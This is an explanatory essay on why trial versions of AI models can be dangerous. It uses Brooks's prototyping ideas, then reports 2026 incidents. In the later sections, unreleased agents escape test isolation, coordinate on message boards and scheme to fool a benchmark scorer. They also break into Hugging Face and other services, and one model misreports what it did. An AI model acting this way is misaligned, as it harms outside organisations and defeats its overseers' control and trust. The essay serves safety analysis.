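# When the prototype is itself dangerous: trial versions of AI systems

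## What is a prototype for, and why was building one thought harmless?

A prototype is a working trial version of a system, which engineers build to learn what the finished system should be. They discard some prototypes once they have learned what they wanted to know, and develop others into the finished product. AI companies also run trial versions of their models before release. Some of these models already have dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause severe harm if misused, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems.

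The classic account of prototypes in software comes from Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's Operating System/360 in the 1960s and later taught computer science at the University of North Carolina. He wrote about prototypes in 1975, 1986 and 1995, and changed his mind over that time.

### Deciding what to build

The fullest argument is in *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986). Managers were hoping for an invention that would make programming ten times more productive, and Brooks told them not to expect one. He divided the difficulties of programming into two kinds. Accidental difficulties come from the tools of the day, such as awkward languages or a long wait for the machine. Essential difficulties lie in the program itself, in working out a large set of concepts that all have to fit together. If accidental difficulties take up half of a team's time, removing them all only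 doubles its output. For a tenfold gain, they would have to take up at least nine-tenths of the time, and Brooks believed that the conceptual work already took up most of it.

So he looked for help with the conceptual work, and he judged that the hardest single part of it is deciding precisely what to build. A mistake here cripples the system more than any other and is harder to correct later. Clients usually cannot say what they want. They may answer that the new program should work like the old paper procedure, but nobody ever wants exactly that. People also find it hard to picture how a program they have never used will behave. Mathematical proof doesn't solve this problem, because it can show that a program meets its specification but not that the specification is right.

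Brooks went on to make a stronger claim, that a client cannot specify a modern software product completely and correctly before trying some versions of it, even with an engineer's help. He gave no data for this, and he knew of exceptions, such as sorting programs, which depend on so few parameters that software can generate them from a description of the problem. But an office system has to fit its users, their habits, the law and other software, and for that sort of program his claim is hard to dispute. If he is right, building prototypes is part of specifying the product. Brooks blamed many failed purchases on the opposite procedure, in which the buyer writes down all the requirements, collects bids and waits for a contractor to build and install the software.

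The published version of *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1987) defines a prototype more narrowly than everyday usage does. A prototype simulates the important interfaces of the intended system and performs its main functions, but need not meet the real system's limits on speed, size and cost. It typically isn't built to handle exceptional cases, respond correctly to invalid input, or stop cleanly when something goes wrong. Its purpose is to make the planned structure real so that the client can test whether it is consistent and usable. Leaving the rest out saves a great deal of work and doesn't affect a client who wants to know whether the screens come in a sensible order.

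### Throw it away, or grow it?

Eleven years before the essay, Brooks (1975) had given blunter advice in *The Mythical Man-Month*: "plan to throw one away; you will, anyhow." He took his model from chemical engineering. Engineers with a new laboratory process for desalting water first run a pilot plant that produces 10,000 gallons a day, before building one that supplies a town with 2,000,000. The pilot plant gives them experience of scaling up and of working outside the protection of the laboratory. He complained that programmers skip this step and promise the customer the first thing they build. That first system is usually too slow, too big or too awkward to use, and the builders have to start again. The manager can only choose between planning to throw it away and delivering it to customers.

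Brooks also warned managers against delivering the throwaway version to customers. Users suffer, complaints distract the builders from the redesign, and the product gets a bad reputation that is hard to repair even with a good redesign. The worst harm he described was a lot of annoyed customers.

The 1986 essay has a second remedy, which keeps the first version and builds on it. Brooks took it from Harlan Mills, who had proposed growing a system by incremental development. The team first gets an empty skeleton to run. It calls the right subprograms in the right order, but each is a dummy that does nothing. The team then gradually replaces the dummies with working code. It has a working system at every stage and can easily undo an addition that goes wrong. Brooks tried this on his students, who usually worked in teams of four, and reported that they could grow much more complex programs in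 four months than they could build. He wrote that enthusiasm jumped when the first picture appeared on the screen, even if it was only a rectangle. His evidence is a teacher's impression of small classroom projects, with no comparison group, although he claimed the same benefits for large projects.

Brooks (1995) gave a bigger example in *The Mythical Man-Month after 20 Years*, a chapter added to the anniversary edition of his book. A Microsoft manager had told him that teams there rebuilt their whole product every night, and that if a build failed, they stopped the process until they had found and fixed the problem. In the same chapter Brooks took back his slogan, which he now thought wrong, "not because it is too radical, but because it is too simplistic."

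He objected to the model of a project that the idea assumed. Most people in 1975 thought of software development as a waterfall: plan, write the code, test the parts, then test the whole, doing each stage once. Throwing away the first result just means repeating the whole sequence. Users still can't try anything until the end of the first pass, so the builders complete a whole system before they learn that people find it awkward, or that it has a "dangerous susceptibility to user error or malice." If they grow the system in increments, users can start testing very early.

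Brooks considered malice, and in 1986 he had also mentioned security trapdoors hidden among program states that nobody has pictured. But he treated malice as one more defect, and his remedy for defects was to let people use the system sooner.

Brooks kept a place for prototypes in his revision. He regarded prototyping and incremental growth as related but separate, and a team can do either without the other. One of his examples of a pure prototype is the Wizard of Oz technique, in which a hidden person plays the part of the computer so that users can try out an interface with no program behind it. The slogan also stayed in use after Brooks retracted it. Tim Bray (2008), in *Build One to Throw Away*, was inclined to call it the most important lesson about software, and a reader wrote in to point out the retraction.

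It may not matter much here which version of the advice a team follows. Both require builders to run something and watch what happens, because they cannot get a complex design right by thought alone. A University of Washington lecture slide, *Brooks' view*, quotes Brooks calling it arrogant to expect otherwise. The 1995 advice has builders run their system earlier and more often, with real users.

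### A payroll prototype

Payroll was one of Brooks's examples. By his figures, the buyer of a two-million-dollar computer in 1960 felt able to spend another $250,000 on a custom payroll program. Suppose such a firm builds a prototype first. The prototype shows the clerk a form, takes the hours worked and the hourly wage, subtracts the tax and prints a pay slip. It has no rule for someone who leaves mid-month. If the clerk types 400 hours instead of 40 for a worker paid two dollars an hour, it prints a slip for $800 before tax instead of $80. If she types a letter instead of a number, it crashes, perhaps halfway through writing a file.

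Nobody minds, because the slips come out on plain paper, the old payroll still pays the staff, and the clerks knew from the start that the program was a mock-up. Within an afternoon they have told the programmers that overtime needs its own line and that some staff have two wage rates. The programmers write this down. Then, as Brooks intended, they delete the prototype and start on the real program with a much better idea of what it should be.

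If the same prototype were connected to the firm's bank account, the lack of any feature that Brooks's definition lets the builders leave out could cost the firm money. The slip for $800 would become a payment of $800, and the crash would leave half the staff without wages. The code is identical in both cases, but it was harmless in the first because it had no link to anything that mattered and could only work out wages.

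Brooks never listed the conditions that make a trial version safe to run, presumably because they nearly always held for the programs he had in mind. The payroll example depends on at least five:

1. The trial is cheap. The prototype costs a small part of the $250,000, so the firm can afford to discard it, and nobody feels tempted to put it to work just to get the money back.
2. It does little when it fails. The damage is a wrong number on a sheet of paper.
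3. The failure falls on people who agreed to try it. The clerks know what they are looking at, and a stranger in another city cannot come to any harm from it.
4. The builders can delete it. Once they have erased their files, no copy is running anywhere else.
5. Nobody wants to steal it. A thief might want the wage records, if the programmers were careless enough to use real ones, but half a payroll program is worth nothing to him.

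Working practice relied on the same conditions. On the Operating System/360 project, each programmer had an area of the program library for his own unfinished work, which Brooks called the playpen. He could do what he liked with his programs there. Control began when he passed a copy to the manager who was putting the larger system together, and it tightened again when a version was ready for wider use. If a program gets more dangerous as more people come to depend on it, it makes sense to leave it unrestricted while it has no users and to tighten control as it gains them.

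Software that controls machinery never fitted this picture well. A trial version of a car's braking software can injure someone the first time it mishandles an exceptional case, and the person crossing the road has not agreed to take part in a test. Engineers therefore test it on simulators and test benches for as long as they can before putting it in a real car. Even so, the damage stays near the machine, the builders can switch the program off and erase it, and a thief gains little from an unfinished brake controller. An AI model can fail all five conditions at once, and much of the reason is how developers make it.

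### How developers make an AI model

Most of the models that matter here are large language models, which take in text and produce text, though many now handle images as well. The core of such a model is a neural network, a very long series of multiplications and additions whose outcome depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Programmers write the code that does the arithmetic, but the weights come from training, which has several stages.

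The first stage is pretraining. The weights start out as random numbers. The training program feeds the network a passage of text, and the network assigns a probability to every word (strictly speaking, every fragment of a word) that could come next. The program then computes an error, normally the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the word that actually came next. If that probability was 0.25, the error is about 1.39. At 0.5 it is about 0.69, and at 1 it is zero. The program uses calculus to work out which way to nudge each weight to make the error slightly smaller, nudges them all, and moves on to the next batch of text. After trillions of words, the network predicts text very well. It has also picked up grammar, facts, programming and a fair amount of reasoning, since all of these help with the prediction.

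A network that continues text is not yet much use as an assistant, so developers usually train it next on examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a faulty program, and an automatic test, another model or a person scores the attempt. The training program then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely and attempts like the low-scoring ones less likely. With enough rounds, the model can get good at long jobs such as writing software, and it can find solutions that no human showed it.

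Safety training uses much the same techniques for a different purpose. For example, the developer rewards the model for refusing to help with a weapon or a break-in, and for keeping within the limits of its task. The stages can overlap, and their order varies between developers.

Nobody in this process writes down what the model will be able to do. Developers choose the text, the tasks and the scoring, then test the model to find out what it can do. Brooks's client had an engineer who could read the program, but an AI developer cannot read a list of abilities off the weights, and so depends on trying the system out even more than the client did.

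Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and enough computers can run the model, so for most practical purposes the weights are the model. They are stored as an ordinary file, which takes up 200 gigabytes for a hundred billion weights at two bytes each. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, partly as insurance against a crash and partly to test the model's progress. A long training run leaves many checkpoints, and the early ones may date from before any safety training. A trial model is one that can run but that its developer still means to change before release. It might be a checkpoint from the middle of training, or a nearly finished model with a few tests to go.

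On its own, a model only produces text. It becomes an agent when somebody gives it tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run commands on a computer, and lets it carry out a task over many steps by itself. A surrounding program runs each command the model writes, returns the result and prompts the model for the next step. In the payroll office example, an agent would be the system with the link to the bank account.

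Safeguards are measures that limit the harm from a model. Some are built into the weights, like the refusals that come from safety training. Others are outside the model: filters that block certain requests or answers, monitoring of what the model does, limits on who may use it, and isolation of the computers it runs on.

Internal deployment means that a company uses its own model for real work, such as writing code or running experiments, often before release. Brooks's library had a playpen, an integration area and a released version, and internal deployment does not fit neatly into any of them. The public cannot use the model yet and the developer may still intend to change it, but the company is already using it on its own systems.

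## Why can a trial version of an AI model carry the full danger?

Brooks defines a prototype as a system that performs the main functions but may mishandle invalid input and exceptional cases, which describes an unfinished AI model well. Developers add many of a model's safeguards after it has gained its abilities. Until those safeguards are in place, a developer may have a model that can write software, look for security flaws and work for hours without help, but doesn't reliably refuse harmful requests or stay within the limits of its task.

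The missing parts matter much more in an AI model than they did in the payroll office. There, invalid input meant a letter typed in place of a number, and the program crashed. For a model, it could mean a request to break into a company's computers, and a model that hasn't learned to refuse may comply and do the job well. An exceptional case might be an agent repairing a program that finds it needs access to a system nobody mentioned. It should stop and ask, but if it hasn't been trained to, it carries on, and a more capable agent can get further before anyone notices.

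OpenAI found faults of this kind in GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026 and designed to handle more complex tasks without human help. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model fell short in tests of alignment, or how well a system follows human intent. According to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model sometimes went ahead with tasks without the user's permission, tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe, and failed to disclose accurately what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that OpenAI had to weigh making the model more persistent against preventing unsafe or unauthorized actions. Persistence helps an agent finish a hard job, but it becomes a fault when the obstacle is a deliberate limit. Further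 training can therefore improve the main functions while making the exception handling worse.

Abilities and safeguards can change separately, so it makes sense to test them separately. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a paper that the research group FAR.AI summarizes on its website, calls on companies to publish test results from before and after they add safeguards. The earlier tests show what the raw model can do, and the later ones show whether the safeguards hold when someone tries to defeat them. If a company publishes only the later results, outsiders learn how safe the released version is, but not what its staff were running before it added the safeguards.

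Developers build in some safeguards before training ends. OpenAI credits its progress on alignment to changes at several stages, from the mix of pretraining data to the grading during reinforcement learning, in its system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety report that accompanies the model. A checkpoint from the middle of that training may already have had some restraint. But OpenAI also describes retesting the model against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its refusals, and running new rounds of automated attacks to check its improvements. A developer that hasn't yet done such testing has little basis for saying how much restraint a trial model has.

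### A mock-up that does the real thing

If a trial AI model finds a flaw in a widely used program, the flaw is real, and so is the risk to everyone who runs that program. A scale model of a bridge, by contrast, can collapse without hurting anyone because it carries no traffic.

The model produces only a description of the flaw and perhaps some code that exploits it, but that text works just as well as if the finished version had written it. The payroll slip needed a link to the bank before it could cost anyone money, whereas the flaw is already in a system that somebody depends on. Whether harm follows depends on who reads the text and what tools the model has.

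Brooks also allowed a prototype to fall short of the real system's requirements for speed, size and cost. Falling short in these ways doesn't make a trial model much safer. An attacker may need only one serious flaw, and a model that is too slow and expensive to sell can still find one in a weekend.

Testers have measured such abilities in models that the public could not yet use. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had developed but not made generally available. The model completed a simulated 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

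Long chains of steps are hard because errors add up. If every step had the same chance of success, independent of the others, the model would have to get each step right about 96% of the time to finish all 32 in 30% of attempts, since 0.963 raised to the 32nd power is roughly 0.3. This picture is crude because an agent can go back and retry a step, but it shows how reliable a system has to be to finish even occasionally.

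With only ten attempts, the model's success rate is very uncertain. A standard 95% confidence interval for 3 successes in 10 runs from about 7% to 65%. This uncertainty matters less because an attacker can also try ten times. At a 30% success rate, the chance that at least one of ten attempts works is 97%, and at 7% it is still about half. This assumes that nobody notices the failures and locks the attacker out, which may not hold on a well-run network. The attack was also a simulation, so the figure is evidence of the model's ability but doesn't predict how often real break-ins would succeed.

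On August 7, 2026, nearly four weeks before it began to release GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI told a news outlet that it "cannot rule out" that the model had Critical cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI reached this view after internal evaluations, expanded its safety testing, and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Critical is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which a developer's own rules require stronger safeguards. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) explains that a model at that level can potentially find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities across well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

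"Cannot rule out" is a weaker claim than it may sound. If a model breaks into a test system, the testers know that it can, but if it fails, they know only that it failed with the tools, instructions and time they gave it. So as a model approaches a threshold, the testers stop being able to say it is safely below well before they can show it has crossed.

OpenAI's own later judgment justified the caution. In September it designated Astra as its first model to reach the Critical threshold and limited the most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cites a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark of skill with software vulnerabilities. OpenAI has an interest in announcing how capable its products are, but it had less to gain from delaying one. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026)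 suggested that the delay may have been the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

### Harm to people who never joined the trial

A trial model can harm people outside the trial. If it finds a way into a hospital's records, for example, it can affect patients who have no idea that a trial is going on. The clerks in the payroll office knew that they were testing a mock-up, and any mistake stayed within the office.

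*AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025 by METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, criticized leading developers' safety policies for concentrating on tests just before release. Such tests suit products whose main risk is to the buyer. A carmaker crash-tests cars before selling them, and a toymaker checks that a child can't choke on the parts. Pre-release tests would suit AI too if most of its risks came from malicious customers or very wide use.

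METR objects that possessing a powerful model, or using it internally, can endanger people outside the company. It gave three ways this could happen. Someone could steal the model. An employee could misuse it, for ideological or practical reasons, without the public ever hearing about it. Or the model could pursue a goal that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or by self-exfiltration, which means copying its own weights to computers that its developer does not control. Any of these could happen before the release test, too early for the test to prevent the harm, and a model might misbehave even during training.

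Cars are an awkward example for METR, because a car can also kill a pedestrian who never bought one, and carmakers test prototypes on public roads. But the danger from a car begins when somebody drives it among other people, and the maker can do a great deal of testing behind a fence first. An AI company that uses a trial model to write its own software is already exposing other people to the danger, because its network is connected to the rest of the world and staff may give an agent broad permissions to make it more useful.

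METR thought testing before release was probably necessary, since it can prevent harm from people who misuse a public model, and objected only to treating it as sufficient. It mainly recommended that companies test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use, forecast what the next model will be able to do, and secure the weights before developing a more powerful one. It also wanted companies to monitor internal use, tell the public how they handle these risks, and give whistleblowers much stronger protection.

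The argument was mostly about what could happen, and METR gave no example of an unreleased model that had harmed an outsider. There have been cases since. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September, according to Mint, a model still in training reached a public chatbot although OpenAI had meant it to work offline. METR's warning about models acting outside their limits during development is therefore no longer only hypothetical, but the incidents don't show how often such things happen or how bad they can get.

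Internal use may also last a long time. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to exist first inside the companies that develop them, and think that some may never be released. They point to a strong commercial motive. AI researchers are a developer's scarcest and most valuable workers, and a model that can do part of their work helps build the next one faster. A company that gets ahead this way could gain more from keeping its best model to itself than from selling access.

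They also consider it plausible that companies run such systems with incomplete safeguards and little scrutiny, but they say there is no public evidence either way. Without that evidence, their suspicion is hard to test, and outsiders could be exposed to a risk they can't find out about, let alone agree to, whereas Brooks's users at least had the program in front of them and could complain.

### Too expensive to throw away

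Brooks could tell a manager to discard the first version because it was supposed to be cheap. According to InfoCity, OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic of training, for GPT-6 Astra at its Stargate data center in Texas. If each chip cost two dollars an hour, a price chosen only for illustration, 100,000 of them would cost $4.8 million a day. The $250,000 that Brooks's buyer would spend on a custom payroll program in 1960 would pay for an hour and a quarter of their use, or a little over half a day after adjusting for inflation.

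A company that has spent this much on a disappointing model has a good reason to keep the weights. Training can start from any saved checkpoint, which keeps most of what the model learned in pretraining. If the company discards the weights, it must start over from random ones and pay for pretraining again.

GPT-6.1 Astra illustrates this. OpenAI shelved its release in September 2026 but reportedly kept the base, so it discarded the product launch without throwing the model away in Brooks's sense. InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026), a Russian-language summary of the Wall Street Journal's report, says that OpenAI expects to use the base for further rounds of reinforcement learning and for new models in the GPT-6 series.

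This is closer to the incremental development that Brooks came to prefer, partly because a team can easily undo an addition that goes wrong. AI developers can similarly go back to an earlier checkpoint, but it is hard to know how far back to go. A programmer can remove a faulty subprogram and see what is left, but the effects of training are spread over billions of weights, and nobody can tell by inspecting them which ones make a model misreport its actions. The cause might lie in the last round of reinforcement learning or much earlier, in the base. InfoCity says OpenAI plans further research into the causes of the problems, so OpenAI presumably didn't know them when it chose to keep the base.

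Keeping a flawed trial model may still be sensible. Starting over would be expensive and could produce the same faults, since the developer would be repeating a process it doesn't fully understand. A model with known faults is also useful for studying them. But keeping it means the company goes on storing, running and training a model it considers unfit for the public.

Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company too, but that it has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. Brooks's project likewise tightened its control as a program approached its users. But a model that can attack computer systems has that ability whether or not it has any users.

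### A copy for almost nothing

Copying a trial model costs almost nothing, and the copy is exactly as capable as the original. A 200-gigabyte file of weights fits on a pocket-sized drive and takes about 27 minutes to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. Running the copy requires expensive computers, though far fewer than training the model did.

Developers routinely copy a model's weights. They save checkpoints and load the weights onto many machines to serve many users or agents at once. A developer who decides to delete the model has to find every copy, including backups and any version another team borrowed for an experiment. This is tedious but possible as long as every copy is on a machine the company controls.

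Once a copy of a model leaves the developer's control, the developer can no longer get rid of the model by deleting it. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, delayed a model whose weights the company intended to publish. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes him as saying, to explain why, that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back." He was talking about a deliberate release, but stolen weights would be just as hard to recover. Unlike a half-written payroll program, an unfinished model may already have most of what makes the finished one worth stealing.

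METR called training "much less reversible" than internal use or public release. If a model turns out to be dangerous, the company can withdraw it from the public, which stops customers from misusing it, and can also stop using it internally. But if the company stops training a model, the weights it has already produced stay on its computers, where someone can still steal them. On this view, the decision to train a model deserves at least as much care as the decision to release it.

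A developer could reverse the training by erasing every copy of the weights before anyone takes one. METR's point still holds because developers seldom want to erase weights that were so expensive to produce. A public model can also be withdrawn, which prevents further misuse but does not undo an attack that a customer has already carried out. Training is different because it leaves behind weights that stay dangerous for as long as the company keeps them, even when nobody is using them.

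### Which trial models are dangerous?

Most trial models are harmless. If a company trains a small model to sort customer complaints and leaves out every safeguard, the worst result is a misfiled complaint. Stix and colleagues limit their concern to highly advanced systems with broad abilities, because small, specialized ones are usually less likely to pose severe risks. They allow a few exceptions, such as models that monitor other models. A monitor can matter even if it has no dangerous abilities, because the more capable model it watches may do harm if the monitor misses something.

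A model without safeguards is dangerous only if it is also capable of doing harm. An early checkpoint of a very large model has had no safety training, but it may barely be able to write a coherent paragraph. A model that weak doesn't need to be taught to refuse harmful tasks, such as attacking a bank. The risk appears later in training, if ability grows faster than the safeguards.

Access matters just as much. A model that is good at finding software flaws and has weak refusals can do little on an isolated computer with a handful of careful testers, beyond producing text that the testers must keep safe. If the company turns the same model, with its weights unchanged, into an agent with a web browser, passwords and permission to run commands, a mistake can reach other people's systems.

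A finished model can also be more dangerous than its trial version because more people can use it. A trial model may have a few hundred users, all of them employees, while a released one has millions. Some of those will try to misuse it, so the release might lead to more harm in total even with good refusals and filters. The developer of a trial model can also watch it closely. In August 2026 OpenAI described a monitoring system that examines a model's internal activity at every token (a word or fragment of a word) and sends suspicious cases to more thorough automated checks. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, they are expected to pause the activity. A company can control its own researchers' use of a model this way far more easily than the public's.

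The danger of a trial model depends on the combination of its ability, its access and its safeguards, and a developer can reduce it by changing any of the three. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for a model that reaches the Critical level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. To apply such a rule, the developer has to know what the model can do. Forecasts help, as do tests on early checkpoints, which let the developer stop training at the first worrying result. But a forecast can be wrong, and even the earliest test can only be run on a model that already exists.

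## What harm have unreleased models done by their own actions?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software when hundreds of agents left the test and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Most of these agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. A few other unreleased models overstepped their limits in 2026, but none is reported to have done as much damage to outsiders. The Hugging Face case is also the best documented, because OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside investigators have each published an account.

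### The attack on Hugging Face

Two OpenAI models took part in the Hugging Face breach. GPT-5.6 Sol was already available to customers. The other was a research model of about the same size, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents. OpenAI's first statement, covered in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), called the research model "pre-release", which suggested that customers would get it later. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, calls it a "research model prototype" that only a few staff used and that the company did not intend to release. On that description, it was a throwaway prototype in Brooks's sense, because OpenAI built it to learn from and customers would see only the results of those lessons.

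The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to exploit it to retrieve a short piece of secret data, the flag, as proof of success. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, on an isolated virtual computer with no internet access.

OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for break-ins, because they would have hidden how well the models could attack. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) lists other missing protections. The agents lacked the customer versions' standing instructions to stay within bounds, and no second model reviewed their riskier actions. On many of its training runs, OpenAI used monitors that read a model's written reasoning as it worked, but it did not use them on these tests.

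Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for days. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the permitted way because the flaw involved turned out not to be exploitable. By the evening of July 8, some agents had found ways to leave messages for one another and to access the internet.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the main message board by July 13. They had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR, about 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

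The agents had much less reason to attack anyone than one would infer from these numbers. Ryan Greenblatt, an investigator from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents needed less than four hours to work out a trick that produced the correct flag for any task. They could have handed in their flags and finished, but they had read the benchmark's published paper and expected the scorer to look through their records and fail anyone who had got the flag the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, but the agents spent the next few days on schemes to fool it, including searching Hugging Face for clues about how it worked.

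On July 10 an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and it shared them with the other agents. The next day agents got into Hugging Face's production systems. Over about two days they ran commands on 41 of the company's servers, took full control of at least one, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected passwords and keys for databases, cloud accounts and the staff messaging system. They also copied some private data and posted part of it on public pages. One agent changed code in a private repository, but the change never reached a product.

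Many of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons METR couldn't establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13.

Some agents acknowledged the problem in their written reasoning. One wrote that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", but that it served the goal. Another waited to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a fellow agent posted "GO", which it took as permission. A few refused and left, but METR found that of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in.

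The counts of agents and messages are probably about right, because METR had a copy of the message board. Its account of the agents' motives is less reliable. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR found that they made errors, suspected that they were too charitable, and could not rule out that they had lied.

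### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble before July. In May, while the research model was still in training, an agent that couldn't find a file it needed left a note on an internal server asking other agents for it. Others found the note and began leaving their own. By May 26 some agents had reached the internet, which was forbidden, and around then an OpenAI team noticed both the notes and the internet access.

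On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using the server as a message board, and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. A week later the agents' activity overloaded the server and took it down. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the flaws it knew about and restarted the tests on July 7. The leaders of incident response did not yet understand that the agents had been communicating, or what this meant. The agents regained internet access a day later.

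Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to see the signs and to act on them, which seems fair. At least two teams noticed signs, and one correctly identified the cause.

Hugging Face discovered the attack itself. The company announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

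OpenAI did not find the answer until July 19, when an alert led to it because agents had gone on to attack OpenAI itself and had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone after July 13, finding the answer might have taken much longer. On July 20 OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in response to the break-in on its systems. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21, ten days after that break-in began and about eight weeks after OpenAI staff first saw agents on the internet.

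Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told Fortune (2026) that reading agents' logs is basic monitoring and that he didn't know why leading AI companies weren't doing it.

Some of the agents on OpenAI's cluster on July 19 ran on a second unreleased model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra. They found stolen key material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to regain administrator access. What one trial model left behind made the next one more dangerous, whereas Brooks's programmers could start each trial with a clean machine.

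OpenAI also had trouble shutting down the research model completely. By July 23 it reported that it had shut down the model's whole family and secured the weights, but on July 29 it found another checkpoint still running. It also had to stop work on models derived from this one.

### Harm beyond Hugging Face

The agents took over a customer's application on the cloud service Modal and launched much of the attack from there. They also stored stolen material in a user's account on another service. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) adds that OpenAI found an agent had entered four accounts on four other public services, though OpenAI rated these intrusions less serious than the one at Hugging Face.

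Independent researchers then found traces of OpenAI agents elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported on September 9 that agents had made close to 30 edits between May and July to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links for one another. At Vanderbilt University, agents requested a single campus news URL tens of thousands of times and in the process wrote someone's access key into a publicly readable log. On September 7, Fortune (2026) described a German wiki whose moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June. An agent responded by posting a workaround for the other agents.

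These episodes count as harm by unreleased models only if the agents ran on one. Either way, Hugging Face and the chemistry teacher had to deal with the consequences. Hugging Face's security staff reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the attack, while the teacher presumably had to work out alone why strangers were editing the wiki.

By October 23, OpenAI had told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The notices came out of a broad review that OpenAI began after the July attack. Each organization may have suffered anything from a break-in to a few unwanted requests, so the number is a better measure of how widely the agents acted than of how much damage they did.

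### Other unreleased models

The attack prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a check of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. The three models responsible were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research test model.

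Each model's task, much like those in ExploitGym, was to break into a made-up company's computers and retrieve a flag. Each model was told in its prompt that there was no internet access. This was untrue because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other about the set-up. The models kept their safety training but ran without the usual filters and monitoring.

The internal model couldn't reach its fictional target, so it scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into a real company's application. It stopped after concluding that the application was real and unrelated to the exercise, but Anthropic thought it should have stopped sooner.

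Anthropic started its review on July 23, found all three cases by the next day, notified the victims on July 27 and published on July 30. The earliest incidents dated from April, but nobody knew about them until late July. Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic had reached by then had noticed anything.

OpenAI had another incident in September, when a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access. According to Mint, the model reached a public chatbot during training. Some reports date the incident to September 2 and others to September 20. OpenAI contained it, and it led to a pause in training. The known contact with outsiders was slight, but the incident came two months after the company had begun tightening its isolation measures.

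In a case that the press covered in March 2026, an agent tried to mine cryptocurrency on the computers where a research team linked to Alibaba was training it by reinforcement learning. None of its tasks called for this. Alibaba's cloud firewall flagged the activity, and the team first suspected an ordinary break-in. The agent diverted computing power that the team was paying for, but no outsider is known to have lost anything.

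The April case with Claude Mythos Preview is milder still. A researcher at Anthropic had asked an early version of the model to escape from an isolated test computer and message him if it succeeded. It did, and he received an unexpected email. Without being asked, it also posted details of what it had done on several obscure public websites. In another case, OpenAI paused access to a long-running internal model that had posted to GitHub.

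The table separates these models from released ones that misbehaved in tests. Only the unreleased models are directly relevant to prototypes, although a released model with its filters off can be just as dangerous during a test. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 is another released model with an incident of this kind.

| Model | Task | Effect on outsiders | Discovery and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Unreleased* | | | |
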